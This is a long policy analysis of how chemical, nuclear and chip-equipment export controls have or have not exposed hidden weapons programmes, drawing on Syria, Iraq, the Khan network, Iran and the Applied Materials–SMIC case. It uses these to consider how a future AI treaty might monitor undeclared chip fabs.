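Isopropanol is an alcohol used in disinfectants, paints and cleaning fluids. Chip factories use very pure grades of it to clean and dry wafers. It also reacts with a Schedule 1 precursor in the last step of making sarin. The Convention does not list it because industry uses far too much of it to track.

Under the general purpose criterion, isopropanol counts as a chemical weapon if a state keeps it for making sarin. Syria declared a stock of it, and according to a report to the UN Security Council (2014), some isopropanol was still awaiting destruction that spring.

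The European Union had by then used sanctions law to fill the gap in the schedules, requiring companies to get a licence to send isopropanol of at least 95% purity to Syria. Three Belgian companies nevertheless exported about 168 tonnes of it to Syria and Lebanon between 2014 and 2016. Belgian customs prosecuted them, and an Antwerp court convicted them in February 2019. It fined the companies and gave two managers suspended prison sentences. The companies said they had not known about the licence requirement. The case did not establish that any of the isopropanol went into weapons.

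The public learned of these exports in April 2018 from the Belgian magazine *Knack* and the Syrian Archive, a group that documents the war. Their researchers had found the trade in a public UN database of ordinary customs statistics. Of all the cases, this one comes closest to an import or export record exposing a suspicious sale. But the statistics were useful because a sanctions rule covered one specific chemical and one destination. A researcher looking for signs of sarin production in worldwide isopropanol trade would have found only legitimate sales, amounting to millions of tonnes.

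A chip regime could also combine a short permanent list with a longer list for particular destinations. Isopropanol would be useless as a general indicator of a secret fab, but a large order of the grade that fabs use, for a region with no declared fab, might be worth asking about.

### An incomplete declaration

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, under threat of American air strikes after the chemical attack near Damascus. It declared 41 chemical weapons facilities at 23 sites. An international operation then removed or destroyed 1,308 tonnes of chemical agents, according to the Arms Control Association's *Syria Pursues Plan to Complete CW Elimination*.

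The OPCW soon began to doubt that Syria had declared everything, and in 2014 it set up a team to assess the declaration. By October 2024, Syria had submitted 20 amendments disclosing parts of the programme it had previously left out, according to the Syrian Network for Human Rights (SNHR).

In April 2020 OPCW investigators blamed the Syrian air force for two sarin attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021) points out that Syria had either kept some undeclared sarin or started making it again. OPCW members responded in 2021 by suspending Syria's voting rights and other privileges, but none has ever used its right under the Convention to request a challenge inspection.

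The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that the Secretariat had raised 26 issues with Syria's declaration since 2014, and only seven had been resolved by May 2026. The other 19 involved potentially large quantities of undeclared or unverified agents and munitions. Syria had declared 26 locations connected with chemical weapons, but the Secretariat had information about more than 100 others that might have been involved.

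Some of those locations may be irrelevant. Inspectors had visited more than 20 of them since March 2025 and concluded that at least four could be declarable. If the same share of 100 locations were declarable, Syria would have left out up to about 20 sites. The real number could be lower if inspectors went to the most suspicious places first, or higher if they have not finished analysing what they found.

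### What inspectors found in 2026

Rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad's government in December 2024, and the new authorities invited inspectors in. In May 2026 an OPCW team visited several undeclared locations in central Syria and near the northern coast. It found dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, as well as chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. Some of the rockets were of the type used in the 2013 attack, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026).

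In June, Syria amended its declaration to add a production facility, two storage sites, some empty munitions and a chemical used to make nerve agents, according to the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026), a transcript of a Security Council meeting. The OPCW's Executive Council restored Syria's rights in July. In August, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first destruction of Syrian chemical munitions they had verified since 2014. The bombs are evidence of concealment, but because they were empty, they are not evidence of a hidden stock of sarin ready for use.

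The search was still producing results late in the year. The OPCW's Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, said a team had identified suspected equipment for producing or using chemical weapons in early November (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*). On 23 November, Syria announced it had destroyed a first chemical missile under OPCW verification (Shatta, 2026, *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*).

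The table separates the kinds of evidence that have come out since the change of government.

| Evidence | What it has contributed |
|---|---|
| Searches by the new government | Syria says its own searches identified sites linked to the old programme, which inspectors could then visit |
| Samples | Material from buried barrels contained one chemical warfare agent in August 2025 and a second in January 2026 |
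| Interviews | Former weapons experts answered questions in several rounds, which helped inspectors judge which locations Syria should have declared |
| Documents | Syria handed over 37 boxes in early 2026, and Sheikhani put the total at about 100,000 documents in October |
| Import records | No published discovery so far, although the documents may include purchase papers |

Before 2024, the OPCW also had intelligence from governments and accounts from people who had left the programme, but it could not search freely. The new government made the biggest difference by giving inspectors access to sites, documents and people that its predecessor had kept from them. Similarly, Libya joined the Convention in 2004 and declared a stockpile, but the government that replaced Muammar Gaddafi found more mustard gas munitions and declared them in 2011 and 2012.

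Cooperation has not solved every problem. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site in the Aleppo area after Syria reported them to the OPCW, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. Fighting in the region also forced inspectors to leave Syria in March 2026, and they did not return until security improved.

It took more than 12 years from Syria's first declaration to find these munitions. A similar delay would defeat the purpose of a chip regime, since an undeclared fab could produce several generations of AI chips in that time. The fab would also be less likely than a chemical weapons programme to reveal its own existence, so the first suspicion would have to come from purchase records, and none of these cases shows that happening.

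### What the controls achieved

Syria's declaration was incomplete, but it led to the destruction of far more material than inspectors have found since. The OPCW verified the destruction of every chemical that Syria declared and removed in 2014, along with all 27 production facilities it had declared by then. Worldwide, inspectors have verified the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared agents, finishing with the last American stocks in July 2023. Intelligence agencies alone could not have done this, because they have no right to enter another country's depots and watch its weapons being destroyed.

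Investigators could also compare later evidence with declared stocks. Syria's declared sarin precursor contained characteristic impurities. After the April 2017 sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun, joint UN and OPCW investigators found matching chemicals in samples from the site and concluded that the sarin had very likely been made with precursor from Syria's original stockpile. A declaration can therefore help to expose what a state left out, even years later. Toolmakers' records of the machines in declared fabs might serve the same purpose if inspectors later found one of those machines somewhere else.

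Deterrence is harder to judge, because a government that decides against a weapons programme because it expects to be caught leaves no case to study. A list of known programmes will therefore always make controls look less effective than they are. Almost every country has joined the Convention, and very few have been caught with chemical weapons since, but many might never have wanted such weapons, which are of limited use against a well-equipped army.

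Syria's later behaviour is weak evidence that controls constrained it. After giving up its declared stockpile, the Assad government repeatedly used chlorine, which is much less deadly than sarin. That would make sense if sarin had become scarce or too risky to produce, though chlorine was also cheap and easy to find. Iraq provides better evidence, because its programme ran short of specific goods soon after supplier countries began to require licences. Iraq could still find other sellers of most chemicals, whereas only one company currently makes EUV lithography machines.

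## Have nuclear export controls caught secret weapons programmes?

Unlike the chemical cases, the nuclear record includes a secret programme that was detected through its purchases. By 1976 Britain had learned that Pakistan might be trying to buy inverters, devices that control the speed of electric motors, to enrich uranium. Inverters are widely used in industry, for example in lifts, but only some run at the high frequencies that suit centrifuges. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025) uses British archives to show that officials inferred from these orders that Pakistan was pursuing centrifuge enrichment.

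Britain was slow to stop inverter sales to Pakistan. The Nuclear Suppliers Group had no controls on dual-use goods at the time, and it held no full meeting between September 1977 and March 1991. Britain asked manufacturers not to supply Pakistan. In late 1978 it decided to license inverter exports and began asking other countries that made inverters, or might be able to make them, to do the same. Pakistan had working centrifuges by about then.

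In the better-known cases that followed, export licensing rarely gave the first warning. UN inspectors uncovered Iraq's main enrichment programme only after a war, and intelligence agencies exposed the smuggling network run by the Pakistani metallurgist A.Q. Khan.

### Iraq's purchases below the lists

In 1981 Iraq decided to enrich uranium by electromagnetic isotope separation, an old method that uses large magnets. *EMIS Procurement*, part of the Institute for Science and International Security's online collection *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks*, gives two reasons for the choice: the technology was largely unclassified, and the main equipment was not on suppliers' nuclear control lists. Iraq planned to make most of the large components itself, but needed foreign materials, parts and machine tools to do so.

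The table shows how it obtained some of them. Most were for Tarmiya, its first production plant.

| Item | How Iraq obtained it | What helped to hide the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Soft iron for magnets | Over 5,600 tonnes from six European companies | Iraq did the final machining itself |
| High-voltage power supplies | About 40 from seven companies, some of which it then copied; Tarmiya needed almost 1,500 | Each order was small, and parts for the copies were easy to buy |
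| Copper conductors for magnet coils | About 800 tonnes from one Finnish company | Very little, and Iraqi officials worried that the product was too specialised |
| Graphite | Purchases from French and British companies | Iraq accepted the grade just below nuclear grade, which needed no export permit |
| Vacuum pumps | Purchases from German, Swiss and Japanese companies | The pumps had many other uses |

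The Finnish company appears never to have questioned the copper orders. Iraq also found graphite so easy to import that it closed its own graphite project in 1989.

One European foundry had nearly enough evidence to expose a hidden buyer. An Iraqi state company ordered six large iron pieces from it. At about the same time, another European company ordered 28 pieces, six of which had the same specifications as the Iraqi order. All the pieces were for Tarmiya's magnets. An inspectorate for chip inputs could look for such matches if toolmakers reported the specifications of their orders as well as the buyers' names.

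A Yugoslav state company built the Tarmiya buildings, believing they were for making heavy military equipment. Iraq barred the company's staff from each group of buildings after they handed it over, so they never saw the separators. By 1990 they had almost finished the site, and Iraq expected it to produce 10 to 15 kg of weapons-grade uranium a year by the mid-1990s. Foreign governments knew nothing of the programme until after the 1991 Gulf War.

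### Split orders and false end uses

Iraq assumed that foreign intelligence agencies would search its orders for patterns. Its central procurement office therefore mixed the shopping lists of several projects into new lists that resembled none of the originals, according to *Illicit Procurement Infrastructure* (Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks). State factories and companies with bland names, such as the Industrial Projects Company, then placed the orders. Staff from the centrifuge programme ran some of these companies. *Iraq's Efforts to Acquire Information about Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Related Technologies* (Institute for Science and International Security) quotes Khidhir Hamza, a senior Iraqi nuclear scientist, as saying in an interview that the programme also avoided buying two or three related items from the same supplier.

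When a purchase did need a licence, Iraq and some of its suppliers made up a use for the goods. In 1987 the German company H+H Metalform sold Iraq nine flow-forming machines, which shape metal into thin-walled tubes, mostly for making rocket casings. The export applications gave their purpose as making milk and oil separators, and Iraq supplied documents to support this claim, according to Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks' *False End-User Statements*.

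Other false statements were harder to spot. In 1988 an Iraqi government office ordered six power supplies from an American company for about $1 million. The office stated in its end-use letter that they were for radio-frequency heating and high-voltage testing, which fitted their general specifications. But five of the six also had the unusually stable voltage that isotope separation requires. A licensing official would have had to know the enrichment method and suspect Iraq of using it to notice this.

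### What American licensing let through

The US Commerce Department approved 771 licences, worth $1.5 billion, for dual-use exports to Iraq between 1985 and August 1990. It rejected 362 applications worth $469 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Dual-Use’ U.S. Exports to Iraq Disclosed* (1991). Exporters shipped only $500 million of the approved goods, according to The New York Times (1991). About $1 billion of the approved total was for military trucks that Iraq could not finance.

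Some Iraqi buyers barely disguised their purposes. In early 1988 the department approved machine tools and lasers worth $1.4 million for a buyer whose declared uses included "rocketcases". *Licensing Mass Destruction*, an analysis by the Wisconsin Project, an American group that tracks weapons proliferation, found that only 24 of the 771 cases went to the interagency group that reviewed nuclear-related exports. The interagency group saw an application for a $24,390 computer for Iraq's Atomic Energy Commission, but not the application for a $2.8 million computer for the same buyer.

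This was partly because the United States wanted better relations with Iraq and applied few foreign policy controls to dual-use sales there before August 1990. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that a congressional subcommittee also blamed poor coordination and the Commerce Department's "institutional bias to promote exports".

The General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, later published a broader audit, *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1994). It examined licences to export nuclear-related dual-use goods to eight countries. For Iraq, it counted 410 applications from October 1987 to August 1990. Officials approved 253 and denied 20, and the rest ended without a decision. Twenty-three of the approved licences were for computer equipment for organisations that the UN later linked to Iraq's nuclear weapons programme. At the time, American licensing officials did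 not know that Iraq was enriching uranium, and they had marked only one of these organisations, Iraq's Atomic Energy Commission, as sensitive.

The auditors had no evidence that the licensed exports had contributed to any country's nuclear weapons, but officials had made few checks that could have found any. In fiscal years 1991 and 1992, they checked the buyer before licensing in only 221 of 8,370 nuclear-related cases (2.6%) and checked the goods after delivery 56 times. According to a separate US government assessment, Iraq may have used computers of this kind to design weapons and run machine tools.

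The checks were often poorly targeted. In the eight countries, about 63% of the pre-licence checks concerned less sensitive items, mostly computers, and about 39% concerned buyers the government already suspected. Embassy staff carried them out, usually without training in how the goods might be diverted. In May 1989 they toured a factory of the Badr General Establishment, an Iraqi state company that wanted an American machine tool, and reported that it was a reliable buyer. The Commerce Department eventually returned the licence application without approving it, and UN inspectors later found that Badr had been a primary contributor to Iraq's nuclear weapons programme.

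A visit before the sale can confirm that a factory exists and has a use for the machine, but not what the factory will do with the machine a year later. For chip-making equipment, a later visit would matter more.

Assurances from governments received even less scrutiny. Between fiscal years 1988 and 1992, the United States obtained 543 promises that exports would not be put to nuclear use, none from Iraq, and did not systematically verify them. One American official told the auditors that checking could cause diplomatic trouble because it would suggest that the United States doubted the other government's word. A treaty that made such checks routine for every buyer would avoid singling anyone out.

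### From Iraq to the dual-use list

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Why were the NSG Part 2 Guidelines created?* explains that the Group's participants wrote the dual-use guidelines in response to the discovery of how much Iraq had relied on uncontrolled goods. They met in The Hague in March 1991 and set up a working group, which met four times over nine months. The full Group adopted the guidelines in Warsaw in April 1992. The current list includes stable high-voltage power supplies of the kind Iraq copied.

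The idea was much older. Participants had discussed "grey area" goods in the 1970s without seriously trying to agree controls on them, and Britain's experience with the inverters had shown why such goods mattered. According to Stewart, the chairman of the working group said that the problem was already known before Iraq's actions, but that the Gulf War gave governments the support they needed to agree quickly. France removed another obstacle in 1991 when it decided to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. France had long refused to accept full safeguards as a condition of supply, which the Warsaw meeting also adopted and which is now the Group's main rule.

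The Group therefore took about 16 years from Britain's first warning about inverters to control dual-use goods systematically. In the meantime it had no regular forum where suppliers could tell each other what suspicious buyers were looking for. An AI agreement could set up such a forum before it had a complete list of chip inputs.

### The Khan network

In the mid-1970s Khan gave Pakistan centrifuge designs from URENCO, a European enrichment company, and returned home to run the country's enrichment programme. He bought equipment through contacts in URENCO's supply chain. His network later sold enrichment technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

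For Libya, the network had parts made to order in countries with weak export controls, and no single company or country along the route needed to see the whole order. In 2001 B.S.A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman based in Dubai, arranged for SCOPE, a Malaysian engineering company, to make 14 semi-finished components for a trading firm in Dubai. According to SpaceWar, SCOPE's parent company said nobody had told it what the components were for. Dawn's *Malaysia to investigate N-related supply* reported that the raw material came from the Singapore subsidiary of a German company.

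American and British intelligence agencies had penetrated the network by then. They followed a shipment of the parts from Malaysia to Dubai and saw it loaded onto the BBC China, a German-owned ship. German and Italian authorities stopped the ship on its way to Libya. The cargo papers listed the contents as "used machine parts", according to a speech by President George W. Bush that the Malaysian politician Lim Kit Siang quotes. On 4 October 2003, officials in the Italian port of Taranto seized five containers. The components were in wooden boxes that still carried SCOPE's logo, according to Malaysian police.

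The seizure strengthened the American and British position in negotiations with Libya, which publicly gave up its weapons programmes in December. It also led to a raid in Johannesburg, where investigators found a system designed to operate 1,000 centrifuges, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network*.

Control lists contributed little directly to this success. The Nuclear Suppliers Group already listed centrifuge components, but Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates did not belong to the Group. Neither country had an Additional Protocol in force, so neither was required under the Protocol to report the exports to the IAEA. The network also operated in South Africa, which was a member of the Group. Wilson Center's *The Black Market in Nuclear Technology* describes how the network used false end-user documents to send sensitive parts to countries with weak controls,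 then secretly forwarded them.

No supplier alerted the authorities either. VOA reported that Malaysian officials called the parts generic and said they could have had many non-nuclear uses. SCOPE cooperated with the police only after the seizure.

*AQ Khan Redux*, a paper from the British defence research institute RUSI, finds that no interdiction in the two decades since has been as significant. Over the same period, the centrifuge programmes of Khan's two earlier customers made considerable progress.

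### Pressure gauges for Iran

Iran's centrifuge programme needed pressure transducers, the gauges that chip factories use in deposition and etching chambers. It obtained many from the American manufacturer MKS Instruments through a Chinese middleman, Sihai Cheng. Cheng supplied 1,185 of them between 2009 and 2011, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Extradited Chinese National Sentenced to Nine Years for Providing U.S. Goods*. At typical prices, they would have cost about $1.2 million to $3.6 million, a small sum in an industrial country's trade.

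The United States bans the export of these gauges to Iran and requires a licence to send them to China. The first ones were shipped to China under licences that the U.S. Department of Justice says were obtained by fraud. Cheng inspected them in a free trade zone in Shanghai, removed their serial numbers and sent the gauges on to Iran. The buyer was Kalaye Electric, which the United States had already blacklisted for its centrifuge work.

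Cheng bought the gauges through MKS's Shanghai sales office, presenting himself as the local representative of a Hong Kong trading company. American agents arrested that office's sales manager, Qiang Hu, in May 2012 on charges of illegally supplying MKS parts to buyers in China. Cheng pleaded guilty in December 2015 and received a nine-year sentence. MKS was not a target of the investigation and cooperated with it.

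The Wisconsin Project's *Chinese Man Convicted on Charges of Exporting U.S.-Origin Pressure Transducers to Iran* cites a published photograph of Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, standing beside MKS pressure transducers in use at the Natanz enrichment plant.

Chinese industry gave Iran cover because China's many factories ordinarily need pressure gauges. An undeclared fab in China would have even better cover, since it could name a real chip factory as the false end user. Cheng removed the gauges' serial numbers, so the numbers could not have revealed where the gauges went. But if inspectors had regularly asked the named buyers to produce the gauges, they could have discovered that more than a thousand were missing.

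### The UN procurement channel

In 2015 Iran and six world powers agreed limits on Iran's nuclear programme, and the UN Security Council endorsed the deal in resolution 2231. The deal also created a "procurement channel" for legal purchases. Before a company could sell Iran listed nuclear or dual-use goods, its government had to get the Council's approval for the sale.

The EU diplomatic service's (EEAS) *Information on the Procurement Channel* describes the first steps in reviewing exports under the Iran nuclear deal. The exporting government sent its proposal to the Security Council, which forwarded it to a Procurement Working Group made up of the deal's participants, including Iran. The group considered the goods, the buyer and the stated civilian use. The deal's Joint Commission then recommended approval or disapproval, and the Council decided. The United Nations (2017) encouraged exporting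 governments to attach a standard end-use certificate.

The deal allowed checks after delivery that went well beyond ordinary licensing. It gave the IAEA access to the places where Iran intended to use Trigger List goods, and let exporting governments verify the end use of dual-use goods.

Few governments used the channel. By mid-June 2017, about a year and a half after it opened, they had submitted 16 proposals. The Council had approved ten, proposing states had withdrawn two, and four were awaiting a decision, according to the UN Security Council (2017). Two proposals were only for temporary exports to an exhibition, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Status of the Iran Nuclear Deal's Procurement Channel*. In one later reporting period, the working group reviewed five new proposals, all from one state. It recommended approving four of them and turned down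 one older proposal.

The United States left the working group in May 2018, when it withdrew from the deal. The UN Security Council (2022) recorded that no government submitted a new proposal in the second half of 2022. By mid-2025 the group had held 99 meetings and had nothing to review (UN Security Council, 2025).

The lack of proposals has several possible explanations. American sanctions probably discouraged many honest sellers, and Iran may have preferred smugglers who asked fewer questions. A channel can review only the sales that governments bring to it, so its approvals and refusals do not show how much trade bypassed it.

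Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of UN sanctions, which took effect in late September 2025. Under resolution 2231, this ended the procurement channel and restored earlier bans on supplying Iran. Iran, Russia and China rejected the move as invalid, but held that the resolution expired on 18 October. Either way, the channel closed that autumn, less than ten years after it opened, and the rights to check end uses ended with it. To allow continued checks on machines already delivered, a chip regime would need those rights to outlast the political agreement behind it.

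### Do export controls slow weapons programmes?

GAO says American controls are meant to raise the cost of a weapons programme and allow more time for diplomacy. By that standard, the controls can work even if a state eventually gets what it wants.

Supporters can point to signs of delay in Iraq's planning. After Western governments tightened controls in the late 1980s, Iraqi managers began to worry that late deliveries would upset the weapons timetable. In July 1990 they were discussing secret purchasing offices abroad, which would start with ordinary orders and take months to work up to sensitive ones. After the UN embargo that August, suppliers agreed to send centrifuge goods to Singapore so that Iraq could bring them in through Jordan. Most got no further than Jordan, and inspectors found them in Amman warehouses years later. However, it was a full embargo that stopped these goods, and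 an embargo is much harsher than selective licensing.

There is less evidence on how much export controls add to a weapons programme's costs. Khan said in 1999 that front companies had charged Pakistan commissions of 15 to 25%, according to Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks. A government that has decided to build a bomb can easily afford commissions of that size.

Licensing records also suggest that controls discourage some attempts. Between 1985 and 1992 the United States approved only one licence worldwide for maraging steel and two for centrifuge rotor assemblies, mainly because almost nobody applied. Officials told GAO that illegitimate buyers knew they would be refused, but many of them may have tried to buy from other countries instead.

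Sceptics reply that determined states find ways around controls. Iraq chose its enrichment method partly to avoid them, and copied power supplies when it feared that large orders would attract attention. *Illicit Nuclear Procurement Networks and Nuclear Proliferation* (Boureston and Russell, 2009) compares four states' networks and finds that buyers and suppliers keep inventing ways to avoid detection. The physicist R. Scott Kemp went further in a 2014 article, arguing that many countries could build simple centrifuges without foreign help. A state could likewise equip an undeclared fab with older lithography machines that no list covers and accept fewer, slower chips.

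Some scholars also think that bad management explains more of the delay than export controls do. The political scientist Jacques Hymans argues in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012) that rulers who interfere with their scientists have done much to slow recent weapons programmes. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Unclear Physics* (2016) traces the failures of Iraq and Libya largely to weak state institutions. One of Iraq's delays fits this explanation well. Iraq had a foundry built in 1988, but the foundry could not make the soft iron needed for Iraq's magnets until June 1990, because the contract had left out the know-how and not because of any export control.

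The two explanations are hard to separate, because export controls tightened in the same decades that badly run states were seeking the bomb. They can also reinforce each other, since a disorganised programme may lose years to a missing part that a capable one could design around. China's chip industry has many experienced engineers and would probably cope with missing parts better than Iraq did, so Iraq's delays are a poor guide to how long controls would hold up a Chinese fab.

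The argument that export controls help detect secret weapons programmes is stronger than either side's argument about whether they delay them, but detection depends on somebody examining the purchases. Britain drew the right conclusion about Pakistan from a few unusual orders for a product that was not yet on a nuclear list. Controls may also have helped to expose the Khan network by pushing it to use a longer chain of factories and middlemen, which intelligence agencies could penetrate. That is a guess, since the agencies have not published a full account of how they infiltrated the network.

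### Warnings from suppliers

Manufacturers are often well placed to notice that an order makes no sense, and some warned governments about Iraq. In 1989 a New Jersey company worried that a sophisticated furnace it was selling could help Iraq build nuclear weapons, but Commerce Department officials said it did not need a licence. The White House blocked the shipment in June 1990, after the Pentagon found out and intervened, according to the Wisconsin Project.

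The British toolmaker Matrix Churchill is a more troubling example. Iraq secretly bought control of the company in 1987 and used it to equip arms factories, but the export applications described civilian uses. In 1989 and early 1990 the company's workshops also made more than 600 centrifuge components to Iraqi drawings. Two of its senior officials were passing information to British intelligence, according to Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks' *Matrix Churchill Group*, yet the government allowed most of the sales because it wanted to protect its sources, learn more about Iraq's arms industry and avoid losing business to other European countries. Britain later prosecuted company officials for deceiving the licensing authorities, but the case collapsed in 1992 when the defence showed that the government had known what the exports were really for.

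Other suppliers noticed nothing or chose not to ask, as with the copper for Iraq's magnets. Companies that become more careful after a scandal often relax again, according to Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks, and if a firm turns down a doubtful order, a competitor may take it.

Makers of the most advanced chip-making machines have few customers, and their engineers often install and service the equipment, so these companies may know more about a fab than any licensing official. But a toolmaker's home government could have the same reasons as Britain to ignore a warning. An AI agreement could require suppliers to report suspicious orders to the inspectorate as well as to their government, and protect employees who report them when their employer will not.

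## What rules already cover chip inputs, and what do AI treaty proposals add?

Toolmakers in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan already need export licences to sell many chip-making machines, and some materials that fabs use also need licences. Governments wrote these rules to keep useful technology from military rivals and, since 2022, to slow China's chip industry, not to find hidden fabs. The AI treaty proposals would create an international inspectorate, but they deal mostly with finished chips and include only a few lines on the machines and materials used to make them.

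### The Wassenaar list

The Wassenaar Arrangement is the closest counterpart to the Nuclear Suppliers Group for chip-making equipment. It is an informal group of 42 governments that agree which conventional weapons and dual-use goods to license. It replaced CoCom, the committee through which Western governments restricted sales to the communist bloc during the Cold War. Neither China nor Taiwan, where TSMC is based, belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement.

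The Wassenaar list covers a lithography machine if its light has a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres, which includes every EUV machine, or if it can print features of 45 nanometres or less. Officials apply the second test with a formula:

smallest feature = 0.35 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. The best immersion machines, which print through a film of water, use 193-nanometre light and have a numerical aperture of 1.35. The formula gives 50 nanometres for these machines, so the list does not cover them, but fabs can print much finer circuits with them by exposing each layer several times.

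The list includes a few materials, such as photoresists for EUV lithography. It also covers phosphine and arsine, two gases that fabs use to dope silicon, if they are more than 99.999% pure. But it exempts gas that contains at least 20% hydrogen or inert gas, so a fab can buy a diluted mixture without a licence under this entry. The Chemical Weapons Convention's concentration limits leave a similar gap.

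Every member, including Russia, must agree to add an item, and members usually get one chance a year to do so. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a paper from the Washington research organisation CSIS, estimates that an addition can take up to three years even in favourable conditions. The founding document also rules out controls aimed at a particular state. Members tell one another about refused licences and some approved sales of the most sensitive goods, but the group has no inspectors, and each government decides what paperwork to require from a buyer.

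### American, Dutch and Japanese rules

The United States has gone well beyond the Wassenaar list. An American company that wants to sell an etching machine to a fab in China needs a licence if the machine is on the Commerce Department's control list. Even an unlisted machine can need one if the buyer is on the Entity List, the department's register of foreign organisations it considers a security risk, or if the seller knows that the fab makes advanced chips. Since October 2022, American engineers have also needed a licence to support advanced chip production in China, even when they work only on foreign machines.

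The advanced-chip rule is the closest current law comes to a catch-all control for undeclared fabs, because it depends on what the fab produces. It originally applied to processors made with 16-nanometre or finer technology and to certain memory chips. Like the nuclear catch-all, it works only if the seller knows or suspects what the buyer is doing.

The foreign direct product rule can also extend American controls to goods made abroad with American technology. A version issued in December 2024 covers foreign chip-making equipment that contains any American integrated circuits. It counts a chip as American if American machines helped to make it, which according to CSIS includes effectively every chip on earth. The 2024 version exempted equipment from Japan and the Netherlands, which had introduced their own controls.

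The Dutch regulation of June 2023 covers advanced chip-making equipment that previously needed no licence, including the more advanced immersion lithography machines. The government later extended it to some older immersion machines and to measuring equipment. In July 2023, Japan added controls on 23 types of equipment for cleaning, deposition, annealing, lithography, etching and inspection. Both governments used existing national powers without waiting for Wassenaar members to agree. Their rules are narrower than the American ones, with no general ban on helping advanced fabs in China and no public list of Chinese chip companies that exporters need special permission to supply.

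Japan and the Netherlands announced their plans for export controls in March 2023, but the Japanese controls took effect in July and the Dutch ones in September. China's imports of chip-making equipment totaled $5 billion in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, according to a Financial Times analysis that CSIS cites. Most of the equipment came from the Netherlands and Japan. Iraq had stocked up in the same way when it expected tighter controls.

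Congress is considering the MATCH Act, a bill that would press allies to follow American controls more closely. It would give the US government 150 days to assess whether allied countries had adopted comparable limits on selling and servicing chip-making equipment (Xinhua, *Roundup*, 2026). If they had not, the Commerce Department would have to extend its own controls to their equipment. The Dutch government called the bill's reach over ASML unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). The bill was still a proposal in early December, when *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (People's Daily, 2026), an article in Chinese state media, quoted the Dutch prime minister calling it "extremely unwise".

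### China's mineral licences

China controls exports of minerals at the start of the supply chain. Since August 2023, its exporters have needed licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in some specialised chips. It later added other minerals, including antimony and several rare earths. Exporters of gallium or germanium must give the commerce ministry the sales contract, a certificate naming the end user and end use, and a description of the importer and the end user.

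Those certificates would do little to help find a fab that makes AI processors, because such chips contain little gallium or germanium, and makers of LEDs, optical fibre and infrared lenses also buy these metals. But through the licences, China already demands from foreign buyers the kind of information an AI inspectorate would want about China's own fabs. China also has broader powers. A regulation of October 2024 provides for a list of restricted foreign organisations much like the American one, and the Export Control Law of 2020 lets the government require a licence for any unlisted item that might endanger China's "national security or national interests".

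The table compares the rules. The end-use documents vary with the type of licence, so it gives only the usual ones.

| Rules | Main chip inputs listed | Usual end-use document | Who receives the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar Arrangement | EUV lithography machines, some masks and resists, pure doping gases | None set by the group | Members share refusals and some approvals |
| United States | Equipment, parts, software and high-bandwidth memory; almost anything for listed buyers | For larger licensed sales to China, a statement from China's commerce ministry | The Commerce Department |
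| Netherlands | Immersion and EUV lithography, some deposition and measuring equipment | An end-use statement, which EU rules make the default for individual licences | The Dutch government |
| Japan | 23 types of equipment, as well as Wassenaar items | A written pledge from the end user | The economy ministry |
| China | Gallium, germanium and other minerals | A certificate of end user and end use | The commerce ministry |

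### Ion implanters for SMIC

The best-documented failure of these controls involves Applied Materials, a Californian toolmaker, and SMIC, China's leading contract chip manufacturer. Applied Materials makes ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into silicon. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses dual-use exports, sets out the case in its *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea*.

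SMIC bought 180 machines from Applied Materials between 2016 and 2020 for about $1.4 billion, and most needed no licence. On 25 September 2020, BIS told Applied Materials that it needed a licence to send SMIC certain goods, including implanters. In December, BIS put SMIC on the Entity List.

Applied Materials asked for licences, but it also sped up a plan its trade staff had been discussing since the spring. Its plant in Massachusetts would partly build each implanter, then send it to a subsidiary in South Korea with the parts needed to finish it. Workers there would complete and test the main modules and ship them to SMIC. The trade staff believed this work "substantially transformed" the equipment into a foreign product outside American rules. They had borrowed that test from customs law, and it is not part of export control law.

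The company completed 54 such shipments, worth about $118 million, between March 2021 and June 2022, and attempted two more. In February 2026 it admitted the violations and agreed to pay $252.5 million, which BIS says is twice the value of the transactions and the most the law allows. Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026), a law firm's note, calls it the second-highest penalty in the bureau's history. The company must complete two audits of its equipment sales to China, and faces a three-year export ban if it breaks the settlement. Reuters journalists Freifeld and Ward reported that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission had closed their own investigations.

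BIS did not explain in its order how investigators learned of the shipments. The first public sign was a subpoena from federal prosecutors in Massachusetts for information about shipments to customers in China. Applied Materials disclosed the subpoena in October 2022, according to Export Compliance Daily's *DOJ Probing Applied Materials' Exports to China, Company Says* (2023). The shipments had ended by then, and the penalty came more than three years later.

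Matching import and export declarations would probably not have helped, because the United States could correctly report exports to South Korea, South Korea could correctly report exports to China, and both pairs of figures would match. A register that tracked each machine to its final customer would have exposed the route immediately, because the factory started building each machine only after SMIC had ordered it. Applied Materials had the same information. Its compliance software blocked shipments to SMIC, but staff manually overrode the block once a machine had passed their mistaken test. An inspectorate could require toolmakers to report such overrides.

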